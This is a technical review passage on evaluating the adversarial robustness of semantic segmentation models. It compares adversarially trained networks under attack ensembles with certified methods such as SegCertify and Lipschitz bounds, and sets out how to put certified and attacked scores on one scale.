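With five attack steps, starting from a robust classifier gives about the same results as six times as much training from an ordinary start, so its main benefit is speed. The comparison doesn't count the training of the robust classifier itself, which is fair for anyone who can download one.

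All these models were trained at 4/255, so their scores at 8/255 are for perturbations twice as large as any used in training. The method also helps a PSPNet, which kept 50.6% accuracy and an mIoU of 11.2 at 8/255, well below the UPerNet. ADE20k, with 150 classes besides the background, is much harder. On that dataset, the UPerNet's mIoU fell from 31.7 on clean images to 17.2 at 4/255 and 4.9 at 8/255.

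PIR-AT models were the only published models in the study that remained robust when re-tested. For the Tiny model, Croce and colleagues reported 71.7% accuracy and an mIoU of 34.6. Halmosi and colleagues, who used more attacks and different image sizes, found 71.84% and 32.79. This close agreement is reassuring, but the tests were not independent because the ten attacks included SEA's losses.

### Large objects and small ones

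The same Tiny model does much worse on the image-wise score, NmIoU. It gets 13.20 under attack, close to the 13.31 of the SegPGD-AT model trained only on attacked images, even though that model's CmIoU is less than a fifth of the Tiny model's. The larger "Small" model follows the same pattern, with a CmIoU of 32.66 and an NmIoU of 12.89. In all the other adversarially trained models that keep any robustness, NmIoU under attack is higher than CmIoU.

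Halmosi and colleagues attribute this to a size bias in PIR-AT models, which protect large objects at the expense of small ones. Their pictures support this explanation. The attack completely removes the small birds in one photograph, while a large bird in another mostly survives.

However, the gap between 33 and 13 is a poor measure of the bias. If a photograph is 74% background and has one object, an attack that makes the model label everything as background leaves the background with an IoU of 0.74 and the object with 0, so the image scores 0.37. Erasing objects can't bring such an image down to 0.13, but adding classes can. If the attack also makes the model label a few pixels as four classes that are not in the photograph, each of those classes enters the average with an IoU of 0, and the score falls to 0.74/6 = 0.12.

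The results of the weaker attacks support the same conclusion. One of the ten had little effect on the Tiny model's accuracy, which fell from 92.75% to 92.37%, or its CmIoU, which fell from 72.09 to 69.07, but NmIoU fell from 74.07 to 20.02. Even if that attack had erased the only object in every photograph, the unchanged background would have kept NmIoU near 50. Either stray pixels labeled as classes absent from the image caused most of the drop, or the scorer treated absent classes differently on clean and attacked images. The formula for NmIoU doesn't specify how to treat absent classes.

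The size bias is probably real, but the pictures are better evidence for it than the two averages. Grouping the objects by area and reporting the share of pixels that survive in each group would measure the bias directly.

### What the background hides

Halmosi and colleagues computed every PASCAL VOC score with and without the background, which fills 74% of the pixels. The SegPGD-AT model trained only on attacked images does poorly on the foreground even without an attack. Its clean accuracy is 79.12% overall but 38.46% on the foreground, which implies that it labels about 93% of the background correctly and has mostly learned to recognise background.

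PIR-AT models do far better here, but counting background pixels raises their accuracy too. Under attack, the Tiny model classifies 71.84% of all pixels and 52.99% of foreground pixels correctly, while the Small model classifies 70.57% and 55.50% correctly. Tiny is therefore the more robust of the two only when the background is counted.

The image-wise scores (NmIoU) that leave out the background are probably too low. For the Tiny model on clean images, leaving out the background raises CmIoU from 72.09 to 79.68 but cuts NmIoU from 74.07 to 42.29. Foreground accuracy can't explain both changes. The scorer likely drops the background's IoU from the sum but still counts the class when it divides, which would halve the score of an image with one object. The NmIoU scores without background can be compared with each other, but not with those that include it.

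### The strongest attack depends on the model

The next table shows the NmIoU that four DeepLabv3 models retain on Cityscapes under some of the attacks. Two of these use the Adam optimiser (PAdam). DAG, an early attack from 2017, follows the gradient of the pixels that the model still classifies correctly and stops once it has flipped them all.

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | PGD-AT, all attacked | SegPGD-AT, all attacked |
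|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| DAG, small steps | 5.48 | 45.29 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| ALMAProx | 1.87 | 1.35 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
| PAdam, cross-entropy | 1.39 | 1.09 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
| PAdam, cosine | 0.00 | 0.64 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
| Jensen-Shannon loss (SEA) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
| Worst of all ten | 0.00 | 0.02 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

PAdam with the cosine loss is the strongest single attack on the ordinary model and on DDC-AT. The Jensen-Shannon loss is strongest on PGD-AT, and PAdam with cross-entropy on SegPGD-AT. On the PIR-AT models, the losses from SEA do the most damage. (The paper's supplement lists the same numbers under different attack names. The names here follow the main text, whose discussion they match.)

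Testing with a single attack can also rank the models incorrectly. Under DAG alone, DDC-AT appears to be the most robust model in the table, scoring 45.29 against 32.80 for the fully attacked SegPGD-AT. Under all ten attacks together, DDC-AT scores 0.02 and SegPGD-AT scores 21.82. A fixed attack is therefore unsafe even for ranking models, although researchers often consider a weak attack good enough for that purpose.

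Choosing the best attack for each model would remove most, but not all, of the error. On both models trained only on attacked images, the strongest single attack leaves the score 1.3 points higher than the ensemble does, because different attacks succeed on different images.

### Newer defences and old tests

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), the largest survey of ordinary models, appeared a year after this study. It ran PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 steps each on 76 segmentation checkpoints across four datasets. Almost all of the models failed completely at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, so those results could not show which designs are more robust. The models did slightly better under l2-bounded attacks, and those with higher clean scores tended to be harder to attack. Twenty steps of three related attacks give only a loose upper bound on robustness, so these results are better evidence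 of how the models rank than of how robust they are.

Researchers have continued to develop adversarial training, but they have not always improved their tests to match. Song and colleagues trained models on images from their EroSeg attack, using up to seven attack steps per image, and compared the method with four others. Their DeepLabv3 on PASCAL VOC has a clean mIoU of 71.49, close to the ordinary model's 76.23, and an mIoU of 26.59 under attack at 8/255. Their method beats the others in nearly every comparison, usually by one to three points.

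The absolute numbers are doubtful for several reasons. The training objective adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones, much like the half-clean batches that failed in the re-test. The evaluation uses a few standard attacks of at most 20 steps and no ensemble. These attacks had not converged, since the model's mIoU fell from 39.88 after ten steps of PGD to 26.59 after twenty, a drop of one third. The paper also sets a parameter α to 0.001, which is probably the step size. If the test attacks used it too, 20 steps could change a pixel value by at most 0.02, or about 5/255, so an attack that started from the clean image could not reach the permitted 8/255.

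Street scenes still lack a good public reference model. In May 2026, Matyasko and colleagues used the DDC-AT PSPNet as the strongest robust model for Cityscapes in one of their experiments, although Halmosi and colleagues had already reduced that network's accuracy to 0.01%.

### Damage that spreads from one region

The attacks so far could change every pixel. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026) changed only one area of the image and reported accuracy separately for the pixels inside and outside it. An attack makes nearly all the labels inside the area wrong, so the accuracy outside shows how far the damage spreads.

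Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested 14 ordinary models on Cityscapes. When random blocks covering half the image received heavy noise, SegFormer-B1, a transformer, kept an accuracy of 77.7% outside the noisy blocks, against 80.9% on clean images. A convolutional DeepLabv3 fell from 80.6% to 58.1%. The order reversed under attack. A perturbation of up to 16/255 in a square of 100 by 100 pixels at the centre of the image cut a SegFormer's accuracy outside the square from 73% to 25%, while DeepLabv3 with a ResNet backbone kept much more of its accuracy. The researchers attribute both results to attention, which lets every part of the image influence every label. Clean regions can then help to label noisy ones, but an attacked square can also cause errors across the whole image. Moving the square to a corner weakened the attack on some convolutional models but made little difference to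 the transformers.

The strongest test runs several attacks in a row on the same square, and each later attack concentrates on the pixels the model still classifies correctly. With a square of 200 by 200 pixels, SegFormer models lost about 60% of their accuracy outside the square after one attack and about 95% after five.

That last figure counts a pixel as lost if any of the five perturbations flips its label. It is an upper bound on the share of pixels that no allowed perturbation can flip. It does not bound the worst-case accuracy under a single perturbation, which is a less strict measure, because the five attacks together can bring the score to zero even if each one leaves many labels unchanged.

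### Models that segment on request

The models discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes, whereas promptable models segment whatever the user indicates with a click, a box or a phrase such as "yellow bus". In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (September 2026), Zhou, Hu and colleagues attacked three promptable models: SAM3, the latest generation of the Segment Anything Model, and its relatives SAM3.1 and EfficientSAM3.

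SAM3 first uses a detector to decide whether the requested object is in the image, then outlines it. The attack lowers the detector's confidence that the object is present, so the model returns little or nothing. The attackers computed the perturbation on frames from SA-CO, a dataset that uses phrases as prompts, while searching for the clicks, boxes and wordings that were hardest to defeat. The perturbation is universal, meaning that the same one is added to every image, and it changes no pixel value by more than 10/255.

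| Prompt and dataset (still images) | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Text, SA-CO | 78.42 | 3.96 |
| Click, YouTube | 60.38 | 12.81 |
| Box, YouTube | 82.24 | 25.41 |

The figures are averages over the three models. Here mIoU measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the requested object, so it is not comparable with the class averages above. The models seem more robust with box prompts than with text prompts, perhaps because a box already gives the object's location. But Zhou and colleagues tested text prompts only on SA-CO, the dataset on which they had computed the perturbation, so part of the difference may come from the dataset. Results also varied widely between models. With box prompts on the YouTube images, SAM3 fell from 88.19 to 4.18, while EfficientSAM3 fell only from 71.04 to 59.43.

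An attacker could do at least as well by adapting the changes to each image as by using a universal perturbation. The worst-case scores at 10/255 are therefore no better than these, and for EfficientSAM3 they may be much worse. Zhou and colleagues also tried distorting the images before segmentation and pruning some of the network's weights. Neither restored the scores under attack, and heavy pruning also ruined the scores on clean images. They did not test an adversarially trained promptable model.

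## Putting the certified and the attacked score on one scale

SegCertify certifies a pixel accuracy of 88% on full-size street scenes, and the best model in the ten-attack re-test kept about 72% under attack. A certified score cannot exceed the attacked score for the same model and budget, but these two scores come from different models, datasets and budgets. The 88% is for a smoothed HRNet on Cityscapes at an l2 budget of 0.17, and the 72% is for an unsmoothed UPerNet on PASCAL VOC at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Most pairs of published scores differ in several of these ways.

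### Which attacks a certificate can be compared with

The two sets of perturbations need not be identical. An attacked score A can be compared with a certified score C if every perturbation open to the attack also lies in the set that the certificate covers. Because a larger set can only lower the minimum,

$$C \;\le\; \min_{\delta \in B_{\text{cert}}} h(X+\delta) \;\le\; \min_{\delta \in B_{\text{att}}} h(X+\delta) \;\le\; A \qquad \text{if } B_{\text{att}} \subseteq B_{\text{cert}},$$

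where h(X + δ) is the model's score on the perturbed image. Croce and colleagues, for example, require the attacked image to keep all its values between 0 and 1, whereas an l2 certificate also covers changes that leave this range. That mismatch is harmless. If the attack has a larger budget or uses another norm, the middle inequality may fail, and A can fall below C without any mistake.

The comparison then takes six steps.

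1. Fix one model, including everything between the image and the label map, such as resizing, noise and voting.
2. Run the attack in the certificate's norm, at the certified radius.
3. Use the same images at the same size, and score the same pixels.
4. Compute the same metric and average it in the same way.
5. Choose one rule for abstentions and apply it to both scores.
6. Subtract image by image before averaging.

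The second step requires little new code. For an l2 budget, projected gradient descent follows the gradient g itself instead of its sign, and shortens the perturbation whenever it becomes too long:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big).$$

The last step catches errors that averages hide. If the attacked score is 10 points above the certified score on two images and 3 points below it on a third, the average gap is a plausible 5.7 points, but there is an error in the third image's scores.

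### Converting between the norms

A conversion is meaningful only if both budgets use the same pixel scale. Croce and colleagues, Halmosi and colleagues and Massena and colleagues all scale pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. SegCertify probably does too, because on a scale from 0 to 255 its noise level of σ = 0.25 would be a quarter of a grey level, and training with such faint noise is unlikely to have lowered the network's accuracy by six points. However, Fischer and colleagues may have added the noise after standardizing the image (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation). With a typical standard deviation of about 0.23, their radius of 0.17 would then be only 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. The usual practice in smoothing is to add the noise before standardizing, and the figures below assume this.

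For an image with d colour values, the two norms satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

A colour image of 1024 by 2048 pixels has d = 6,291,456 values, and √d is about 2,508. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 therefore has an l2 norm of 2,508 × 8/255 = 78.7, about 460 times the certified radius of 0.17. The certificate covers all l-infinity perturbations up to 0.17/2,508, or about 0.017/255.

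| Image size | Colour values | l2 norm of a full 8/255 change | l-infinity budget that an l2 radius of 0.17 fully covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.78/255 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 6.96 | 0.20/255 |
| 480 × 480 | 691,200 | 26.1 | 0.052/255 |
| 512 × 1024 | 1,572,864 | 39.3 | 0.035/255 |
| 1024 × 2048 | 6,291,456 | 78.7 | 0.017/255 |

A certificate at 0.17 therefore gives no protection against the usual l-infinity attacks. Even ALMAProx's median perturbation of 0.24/255 on an undefended Cityscapes network is about 14 times the budget that the certificate fully covers. Certifying a large enough radius is not practical. With 100,000 unanimous noisy copies, smoothing certifies a radius of 3.8σ, so a radius of 78.7 would require σ of about 21, which is 21 times the entire pixel range. For a 32 by 32 image, σ = 0.46 would be enough to cover the same l-infinity budget.

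The certificate does not establish whether the smoothed model fails at 8/255, and only an attack on that model could show that it does. An l2 budget of 0.17 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 43/255, which an l-infinity budget of 8/255 forbids. It lets the attacker change at most 29 values by the full 8/255, but the l-infinity budget allows every value to change that much. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so a certificate at 8/255 would not imply the one at 0.17 either. The factor of 460 compares the lengths of two vectors and does not measure how much more robust one model is than another.

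Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, treat the difference between l2 certificates and accuracy under l-infinity attacks as one gap, which their image classifier is meant to narrow. They report certified accuracies up to an l2 radius of 2.0. On the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, this radius covers every l-infinity change up to 9.2/255, so the certified accuracy at 2.0 is also a valid lower bound on accuracy at 8/255. On ImageNet images at the common size of 224 by 224, it covers only changes up to 1.3/255, so the difference between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack at 8/255 has no clear meaning. The certificates also need checking, because the paper states that a stack of blocks, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, also has a constant of at most 2. In general these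 constants multiply, so the bound for ten such blocks could reach 1,024.

### What counts as the same model

A smoothed model and its base model are different models, even though they share all their weights. An attack on the base model bounds only the base model's accuracy, and the base model may be far more fragile than the majority vote over its predictions on noisy inputs. Lipschitz networks avoid this mismatch because the certificate applies directly to the network that produces the labels.

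Massena and colleagues compared the two kinds of certificate on the same weights. They trained a Lipschitz network on Oxford-IIIT Pet images resized to 128 by 128 pixels and certified it at an l2 budget of 0.1. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies per image before its certified accuracy passed that of the Lipschitz bound, and it took about 2,000 times as long. On Cityscapes, where SegCertify ran on an unconstrained network, 80 copies were enough. Much of smoothing's lead on street scenes therefore probably comes from the more accurate base network rather than a tighter proof, although the datasets and confidence levels also differ. The two certificates still cover different predictors, since the Lipschitz bound applies to the network itself while SegCertify certifies the vote over the network's predictions on the noisy copies.

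Among published pairings, one from the same group comes closest to meeting all the conditions. On 500 pet images, they plotted the Lipschitz network's certified accuracy next to its accuracy under three l2 attacks, keeping the most damaging attack for each image. Both scores use the same model, norm, images and metric. One weakness is that the attacks include ALMA, which, like its relative ALMAProx, is not designed to do the most damage at a fixed budget.

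### Counting abstentions as errors

A Lipschitz network labels every pixel and SegCertify does not, so Massena and colleagues needed a score that suits both. Their certified robust pixel accuracy (CRPA) is the share of all pixels that have a certified and correct label. For smoothing it is

$$\mathrm{CRPA} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{\omega\in\Omega} I\big[\hat{Y}_\omega \neq \varnothing \ \text{and}\ \hat{Y}_\omega = Y_\omega\big],$$

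where Ω is the set of pixels, Ŷ the returned label, Y the true one and ∅ an abstention. For the Lipschitz network it is one minus the largest share of pixels that can be wrong within the budget. The reason they give for the rule is that a missing label also hampers whatever system has to act on the segmentation.

The attacked score that matches CRPA is the accuracy of the plain majority vote, which returns the most frequent class at every pixel and never abstains. An attack within the radius does not change the most frequent class at a certified pixel, so CRPA is a lower bound on the accuracy of this vote under attack, with the stated confidence. Such an attack can still make the model abstain at a certified pixel, as the 76% example showed. If the evaluator counts this abstention as an error, the attacked accuracy can drop below CRPA although the certificate is sound.

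CRPA can rank models badly when abstaining is useful. Suppose a car brakes for any part of its path that has no certified label. On 100 pixels of that path, model A labels every pixel, while model B abstains on uncertain ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | CRPA | Accuracy on labelled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 85 | 1 | 14 | 85% | 98.8% |

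Model A has the higher CRPA. But if its ten wrong pixels are a pedestrian labelled as road, a car using model A would drive on where a car using model B would brake. If a wrong label has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of w, model A's total penalty is 10 and model B's is 1 + 14w, so model B is better whenever w is below 0.64. CRPA corresponds to w = 1, which suits a system with no fallback.

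Leaving abstentions out of the score errs in the opposite direction, because a model that correctly labelled one easy sky pixel and abstained on the other 99 would have an accuracy of 100%. CRPA is better for comparison with an attack because the attacked networks label every pixel. For a system that can pass pixels to a person or another sensor, the shares of correct, wrong and abstained pixels are more useful because readers can choose a suitable w. All three shares have to refer to the same pixels.

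### What 100 images can show

Fischer and colleagues evaluated every fifth Cityscapes test image, 100 in total, because certification is slow. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across images, the average over 100 images has a standard error of one point. Two studies could then differ by two or three points just because they used different images. Massena and colleagues found a smaller spread over five runs of SegCertify, but if those runs reused the same images, the spread may reflect only the random noise of smoothing.

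The mIoU is more sensitive than accuracy to which images are sampled. Suppose a class appears in ten of 500 images. A random sample of 100 misses it about one time in ten and often contains only one or two examples. With 19 classes, a 30-point change in that class's IoU moves the mIoU by 1.6 points. Fischer and colleagues also use the image-by-image mIoU, while Croce and colleagues use the pooled one, so their scores would differ even on identical label maps.

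None of this affects the ordering of C and A if both scores come from the same images. It does limit how far the measured gap applies to the rest of the dataset.

### Resizing, cropping and tiling

Fischer and colleagues measure the perturbation on the full-size image even when the network runs on a reduced copy, so the reduction is part of their model. Halmosi and colleagues first reduce Cityscapes images to 1024 by 512 pixels and then attack the small image. For an l-infinity budget, the order of perturbing and reducing makes little difference. If each new pixel is the average of four old ones, changing the old pixels by at most 8/255 each changes the new one by at most 8/255.

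Image size makes a large difference to an l2 budget, so it needs to be stated along with the pixel scale. When each pixel of the small image is the average of four original pixels, the square of its change is at most a quarter of the sum of their squared changes. The l2 norm of the perturbation is therefore at most half as large on the small image as on the original, and a certified radius of 0.17 on the small image corresponds to a radius of at least 0.34 on the full-size one.

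Cropping changes which pixels are scored. Croce and colleagues resize PASCAL VOC images to 512 by 512 and keep the central 473 by 473, which drops the outer 15% of the pixels. If a model had an accuracy of 80% in the centre and 60% near the border, the crop would raise its score from 77% to 80%. Halmosi and colleagues keep the whole image, but they report scaling the longer side to 512 pixels in the main text and the shorter side in the supplement. For a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, scaling the shorter side gives 78% more pixels than scaling the longer side. Only the code can show which scaling produced the scores.

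Tiling causes a more basic problem, because the original evaluations of DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT attacked the overlapping crops instead of the whole image. Suppose a road pixel lies in two crops. After the attack, one crop gives road a probability of 0.4 and pavement 0.6, and the other gives road 0.7. The average for road is 0.55, so the pixel counts as correct although the attack succeeded in one crop. If each crop has its own perturbation, the same pixel may also change in two different ways, in which case no single attacked image exists. The resulting score does not bound the robustness of either the model that labels whole images or the model that labels tiles. A valid test would perturb the whole image once and run the complete tiling procedure on it.

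Other averaging at test time is also part of the model. Fischer and colleagues ran their noise-trained network on six sizes of each Cityscapes image, plus mirrored copies, and averaged the outputs. This averaging raised the mIoU without smoothing from 0.57 to 0.60, but it lowered the certified mIoU from 0.59 to 0.57 and increased the time per image from 93 seconds to over 17 minutes. A table that paired the averaged model's clean score with the plain model's certified score would combine results from two different models.

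### The published protocols

The table compares five ways of reporting robustness, including SemSegBench, the segmentation half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench*.

| Protocol | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SegCertify's reporting (Fischer and colleagues) | l2 radius, confidence, number of noisy copies, rule for choosing the 100 images, abstention rate | Any attack on the same model; how many uncertified pixels are wrong and how many abstentions |
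| SEA (Croce and colleagues) | l-infinity norm, three losses with 300 steps each, values from 0 to 1, background counted, pooled mIoU | l2 budgets, abstentions, small objects |
| Ten attacks with image-wise mIoU (Halmosi and colleagues) | 8/255 in l-infinity, whole images, worst attack for each image, scores with and without background | Other budgets, classes absent from an image, exact image size |
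| CRPA (Massena and colleagues) | One certified score for methods with and without abstention | Norm, budget, images, and the different costs of a wrong label and an abstention |
| SemSegBench (*SemSegBench & DetecBench*) | PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD under l-infinity and l2, 20 steps, public code and results | Certificates, abstentions, stronger attacks |

Of the ten attacks, those that search for a minimal perturbation ignore the background on PASCAL VOC, while the others try to mislabel it too. Halmosi and colleagues score all ten with the same metrics, so the minimal-perturbation attacks are at a disadvantage whenever a metric includes the background.

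SemSegBench has the most useful notation. The name of its reliability measure includes the norm, the budget and the number of attack steps, so ℓ∞-ReM⁸₂₀ is the mIoU under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 with 20 steps. Because it includes ℓ2 attacks, it is also the natural starting point for a comparison with smoothing or Lipschitz certificates, though that comparison would need attacks with more than 20 steps and more metrics than mIoU. The benchmark focuses on mIoU because its metrics agree closely, but that agreement was found on mostly undefended models and did not hold for the adversarially trained models in the ten-attack study.

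None of the five protocols requires both a certified and an attacked score for the same model. An evaluator can combine the two scores by taking CRPA and the certificate's l2 radius, then running SEA's losses with the l2 steps given above on the same images.

### What a checkable report must state

- The weights and the full prediction procedure, including resizing, tiles, mirrored copies, the noise level σ, the threshold τ and the number of noisy copies.
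- The pixel scale, the norm, every budget tested, and whether attacked images must stay within the valid range.
- The size of the image to which the perturbation applies, and whether any resizing or cropping happens before or after it.
- The dataset and split, the number of images and the rule that selected them, preferably with a list of file names.
- The pixels that count, with separate statements about void pixels and the background.
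- Whether the claim concerns the correct label or an unchanged one.
- The metric, whether it pools pixels over the test set or averages over images, and how it treats classes that an image does not contain.
- The shares of correct, wrong and abstained pixels, and how the score treats an abstention that appears only under attack.
- The certification method, whether it counts pixels separately or jointly, and whether its confidence applies to each pixel, each image or the whole test set.
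- The losses, steps, step sizes and random starts of each attack, the rule for choosing between attacks, and how the attack obtains gradients from a smoothed model.
- The clean, certified and attacked scores at the same budgets, with the values for each image in a file.
- The code version, the hardware and the time per image.

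## Finding out what causes the gap that remains

Suppose a smoothed model has a certified accuracy of 60% and an accuracy under attack of 85%, and both scores follow one protocol. The 25 points between them can come from the attack, the proof or the sampling:

$$A - C = (A - h_\epsilon) + (h_\epsilon - C_\infty) + (C_\infty - C).$$

A is the attacked score, C the certified score and $h_\epsilon$ the true worst-case score. $C_\infty$ is the score that the same proof would give with unlimited noisy copies. A weak attack makes $A - h_\epsilon$ large, a loose proof makes $h_\epsilon - C_\infty$ large, and too few copies make $C_\infty - C$ large. A Lipschitz certificate uses no sampling, so $C_\infty - C$ is zero. Nobody knows $h_\epsilon$ or $C_\infty$ for a large network, but an evaluator can change the attack, the proof or the number of copies one at a time and see whether A or C changes.

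| Suspected cause | Test | Result that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few noisy copies | Certify again with several times as many copies and the same model and noise | The certified score rises |
| Loose proof | Certify the same model with a different proof, or compare with an exact solver on a tiny network | The other proof certifies much more, or the exact value is much higher |
| Weak attack | Add another loss or optimiser, and start from the best perturbation found at a smaller budget | The attacked score falls |

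If a second attack lowers the measured robustness, the first attack's weakness caused the part of the gap that disappears. An unchanged score is weaker evidence about the cause, because the second attack may fail for the same reason as the first.

### A certified score that rises with the budget

In the Cityscapes comparison by Massena and colleagues, SegCertify scored 83.13% at a budget of 0.1 with 80 noisy copies, and about 1.7 points higher at a budget of 0.17 with 120 copies. A certificate at 0.17 also holds at 0.1, so if both results describe the same network, the score at 0.1 is too low by about that much.

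Sampling has a much larger effect in the other two rows of the comparison. The fourth column below gives the smallest number of voting copies that lets a unanimous pixel pass the test, calculated for a 1024 by 1024 pixel image and the lowest threshold τ that covers the budget.

| Budget (l2) | Best σ | Copies used | Fewest copies that can certify a pixel | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
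| 0.1 | 0.3 | 60 | 46 | 53.48% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80 | 57 | 83.13% |
| 0.17 | 0.4 | 60 | 51 | 38.91% |
| 0.17 | 0.2 | 120 | 95 | 84.84% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.17, certifying a pixel takes at least 95 noisy copies of the image with σ = 0.2 and 62 with σ = 0.3, however stable the network is. With only 60 copies, the best remaining choice was σ = 0.4, which hides more of the image. Using 120 copies made σ = 0.2 usable and more than doubled the certified accuracy. Anyone who saw only the 60-copy result might wrongly conclude that smoothing doesn't work on street scenes at this budget.

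The extra copies may not fully explain the small rise from 83.13% to 84.84%. With the lowest possible τ for each budget, a pixel needs 78 of 80 votes at 0.1 and 119 of 120 at 0.17, so the test is stricter at the larger budget. If the run at 0.1 instead used SegCertify's usual τ of 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.135, all 80 votes had to agree, which would explain the rise. Massena and colleagues list σ and the confidence level for these runs but not τ. Certifying again at 0.1 with 120 copies and the same τ as at 0.17 would settle the question.

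SegCertify abstains needlessly when a pixel's true vote share is above τ but the test fails to confirm it. Fischer and colleagues could measure this in their simulation of 100 pixels because they set the error rates and so knew which pixels should pass. With 100 copies for choosing the class and 100 for testing it, SegCertify abstained on more and more of the pixels that should have passed as the error rate grew to 10%. With 1,000 copies for each step, it certified nearly all of them.

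They attribute the failures mainly to wrong guesses of the class, which seems unlikely because the simulation has two classes, and a pixel with an error rate of 10% almost never loses a majority vote over 100 copies. The test itself is a better explanation, since it requires 93 of 100 votes here, and a pixel with a true share of 90% reaches that number about one time in five. Wrong guesses are more plausible on street scenes, where ten copies choose among 19 classes, so increasing both batches is worthwhile.

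The shape of the curve also helps to identify the cause. A sudden collapse, like the one on Cityscapes past τ = 0.92, suggests too few copies. Fischer and colleagues also certified networks that label the parts of three-dimensional objects, given as clouds of 2,048 points. The accuracy of these networks declined gradually, in one case from 62% at τ = 0.75 to 41% at 0.95 and 20% at 0.99. Too few copies can't explain this decline, because they used 10,000 at the two higher thresholds. The network's labels fluctuate because a point that moves a little may land on a different part of the object.

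### Two proofs for the same network

Running both certificates on the same network separates the effect of a tighter proof from the effect of a more accurate network. Massena and colleagues did this on 128 by 128 pixel pet photographs at a budget of 0.1. SegCertify outperformed the Lipschitz bound only when it used more than about 1,000 noisy copies, even with the best of seven noise levels chosen for each number of copies.

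With fewer copies, SegCertify loses more to sampling than the Lipschitz bound loses to its looser proof. Beyond 1,000 copies, the Lipschitz bound loses more, which suggests that it leaves some of the network's robustness unproven. More copies also allow weaker noise. At this image size and budget, certifying a pixel takes at least 83 copies at σ = 0.1 and 622 at σ = 0.05. With weak noise, the smoothed model behaves much like the network itself, so the comparison becomes more informative with more copies.

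A regression example isolates the proof better. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify smoothed models that output a number. The smoothed prediction is the average output over noisy copies, and the certified radius is the largest perturbation for which this average provably moves by no more than a tolerance. One of their proofs uses the mean, the variance and the range of the outputs. Another adds the length of the average's gradient, which limits how fast it can change. On a network that estimates the rotation of handwritten digits, with σ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 10 degrees, the gradient raised the mean certified radius from 0.059 to 0.156. The smoothed model was identical in both cases, so nearly all of the difference was slack in the simpler proof. (The confidence levels differ slightly, at 97.5% and 95%.)

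For a Lipschitz network, an evaluator can also run a quick check that requires no second certificate. The proof assumes that a perturbation of size ε can change the logits by as much as Lε in total. The evaluator searches for the perturbation of at most that size that changes a particular image's logits the most. If the largest change found is 0.3Lε, the assumption is probably too pessimistic by a factor of about three near that image. If the change is close to Lε, the certificate may still be loose, because the logits may move in a direction that flips few labels.

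### One network, one norm, 500 photographs

The most direct published comparison of a certificate with attacks on segmentation is by Massena and colleagues, who used 500 pet photographs and the attacks ALMA, ASMA and PDPGD. Certified and attacked accuracy are close at small budgets, and the gap between them widens as the budget grows. The paper plots the values but doesn't list them.

Some widening of the gap is inevitable, because both scores equal the clean accuracy at a budget of zero and any slack in the proof or the attack can appear only as the budget increases. At a very large budget, both scores reach zero and the gap closes again. The certified loss under the joint Lipschitz bound also grows quickly. If every pixel had the same radius, doubling the budget would quadruple the number of labels that lose certification, so a loss of 2% of the pixels would become 8% at twice the budget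 and 32% at four times. Real attacks need not follow the same curve.

Massena and colleagues give three explanations for the remaining gap. First, they consider the bounds tight at small budgets, but say that larger budgets require networks trained to be more robust and less accurate. Second, as the budget grows, fewer of the output changes that the certificate allows for correspond to a real image. Third, attacks may miss the worst perturbation, so the accuracy measured under attack may be too high.

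All three explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not show how much each contributes. Retraining the network at a higher or lower temperature and plotting both curves again could test the explanation about training. If a network with larger margins keeps a small gap up to a larger budget, the original network was unsuited to that budget.

The attack is the easiest possible cause to check, and there is reason to suspect it is too weak. ALMA and PDPGD look for the smallest perturbation that causes a chosen amount of damage, and the related ALMAProx did badly when Halmosi and colleagues clipped its perturbations to a fixed budget. A fixed-budget attack with a masked loss could well lower the curve for the pet images. For one of the three attacks, the paper cites the 2017 work that introduced DAG, so anyone repeating the test would need to check the code to see which attacks ran.

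The certificate can also help aim the attack. Sorting the pixels by certified radius shows which labels the proof doesn't cover at a given budget, and an attacker can concentrate the loss on those pixels. If the attack flips most of them, the certificate is nearly tight on that image. If it flips few, the gap may come from a loose proof or a weak attack, but the evaluator knows which pixels to examine.

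### What to attack when the certificate covers a vote

A smoothed model's certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, so an attack on the base model gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the vote's robustness. The base model may be more fragile than the vote, in which case its accuracy under attack can fall below the certified accuracy even though the certificate is correct. The base model may also keep a label that the vote loses, because the network handles the image better without added noise.

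A vote count has no useful gradient, so an attack on the smoothed model needs a substitute. One option is to average the class probabilities over m noisy copies,

$$\bar{p}_\omega(\delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{softmax}\, f(X+\delta+\eta_j)_\omega,$$

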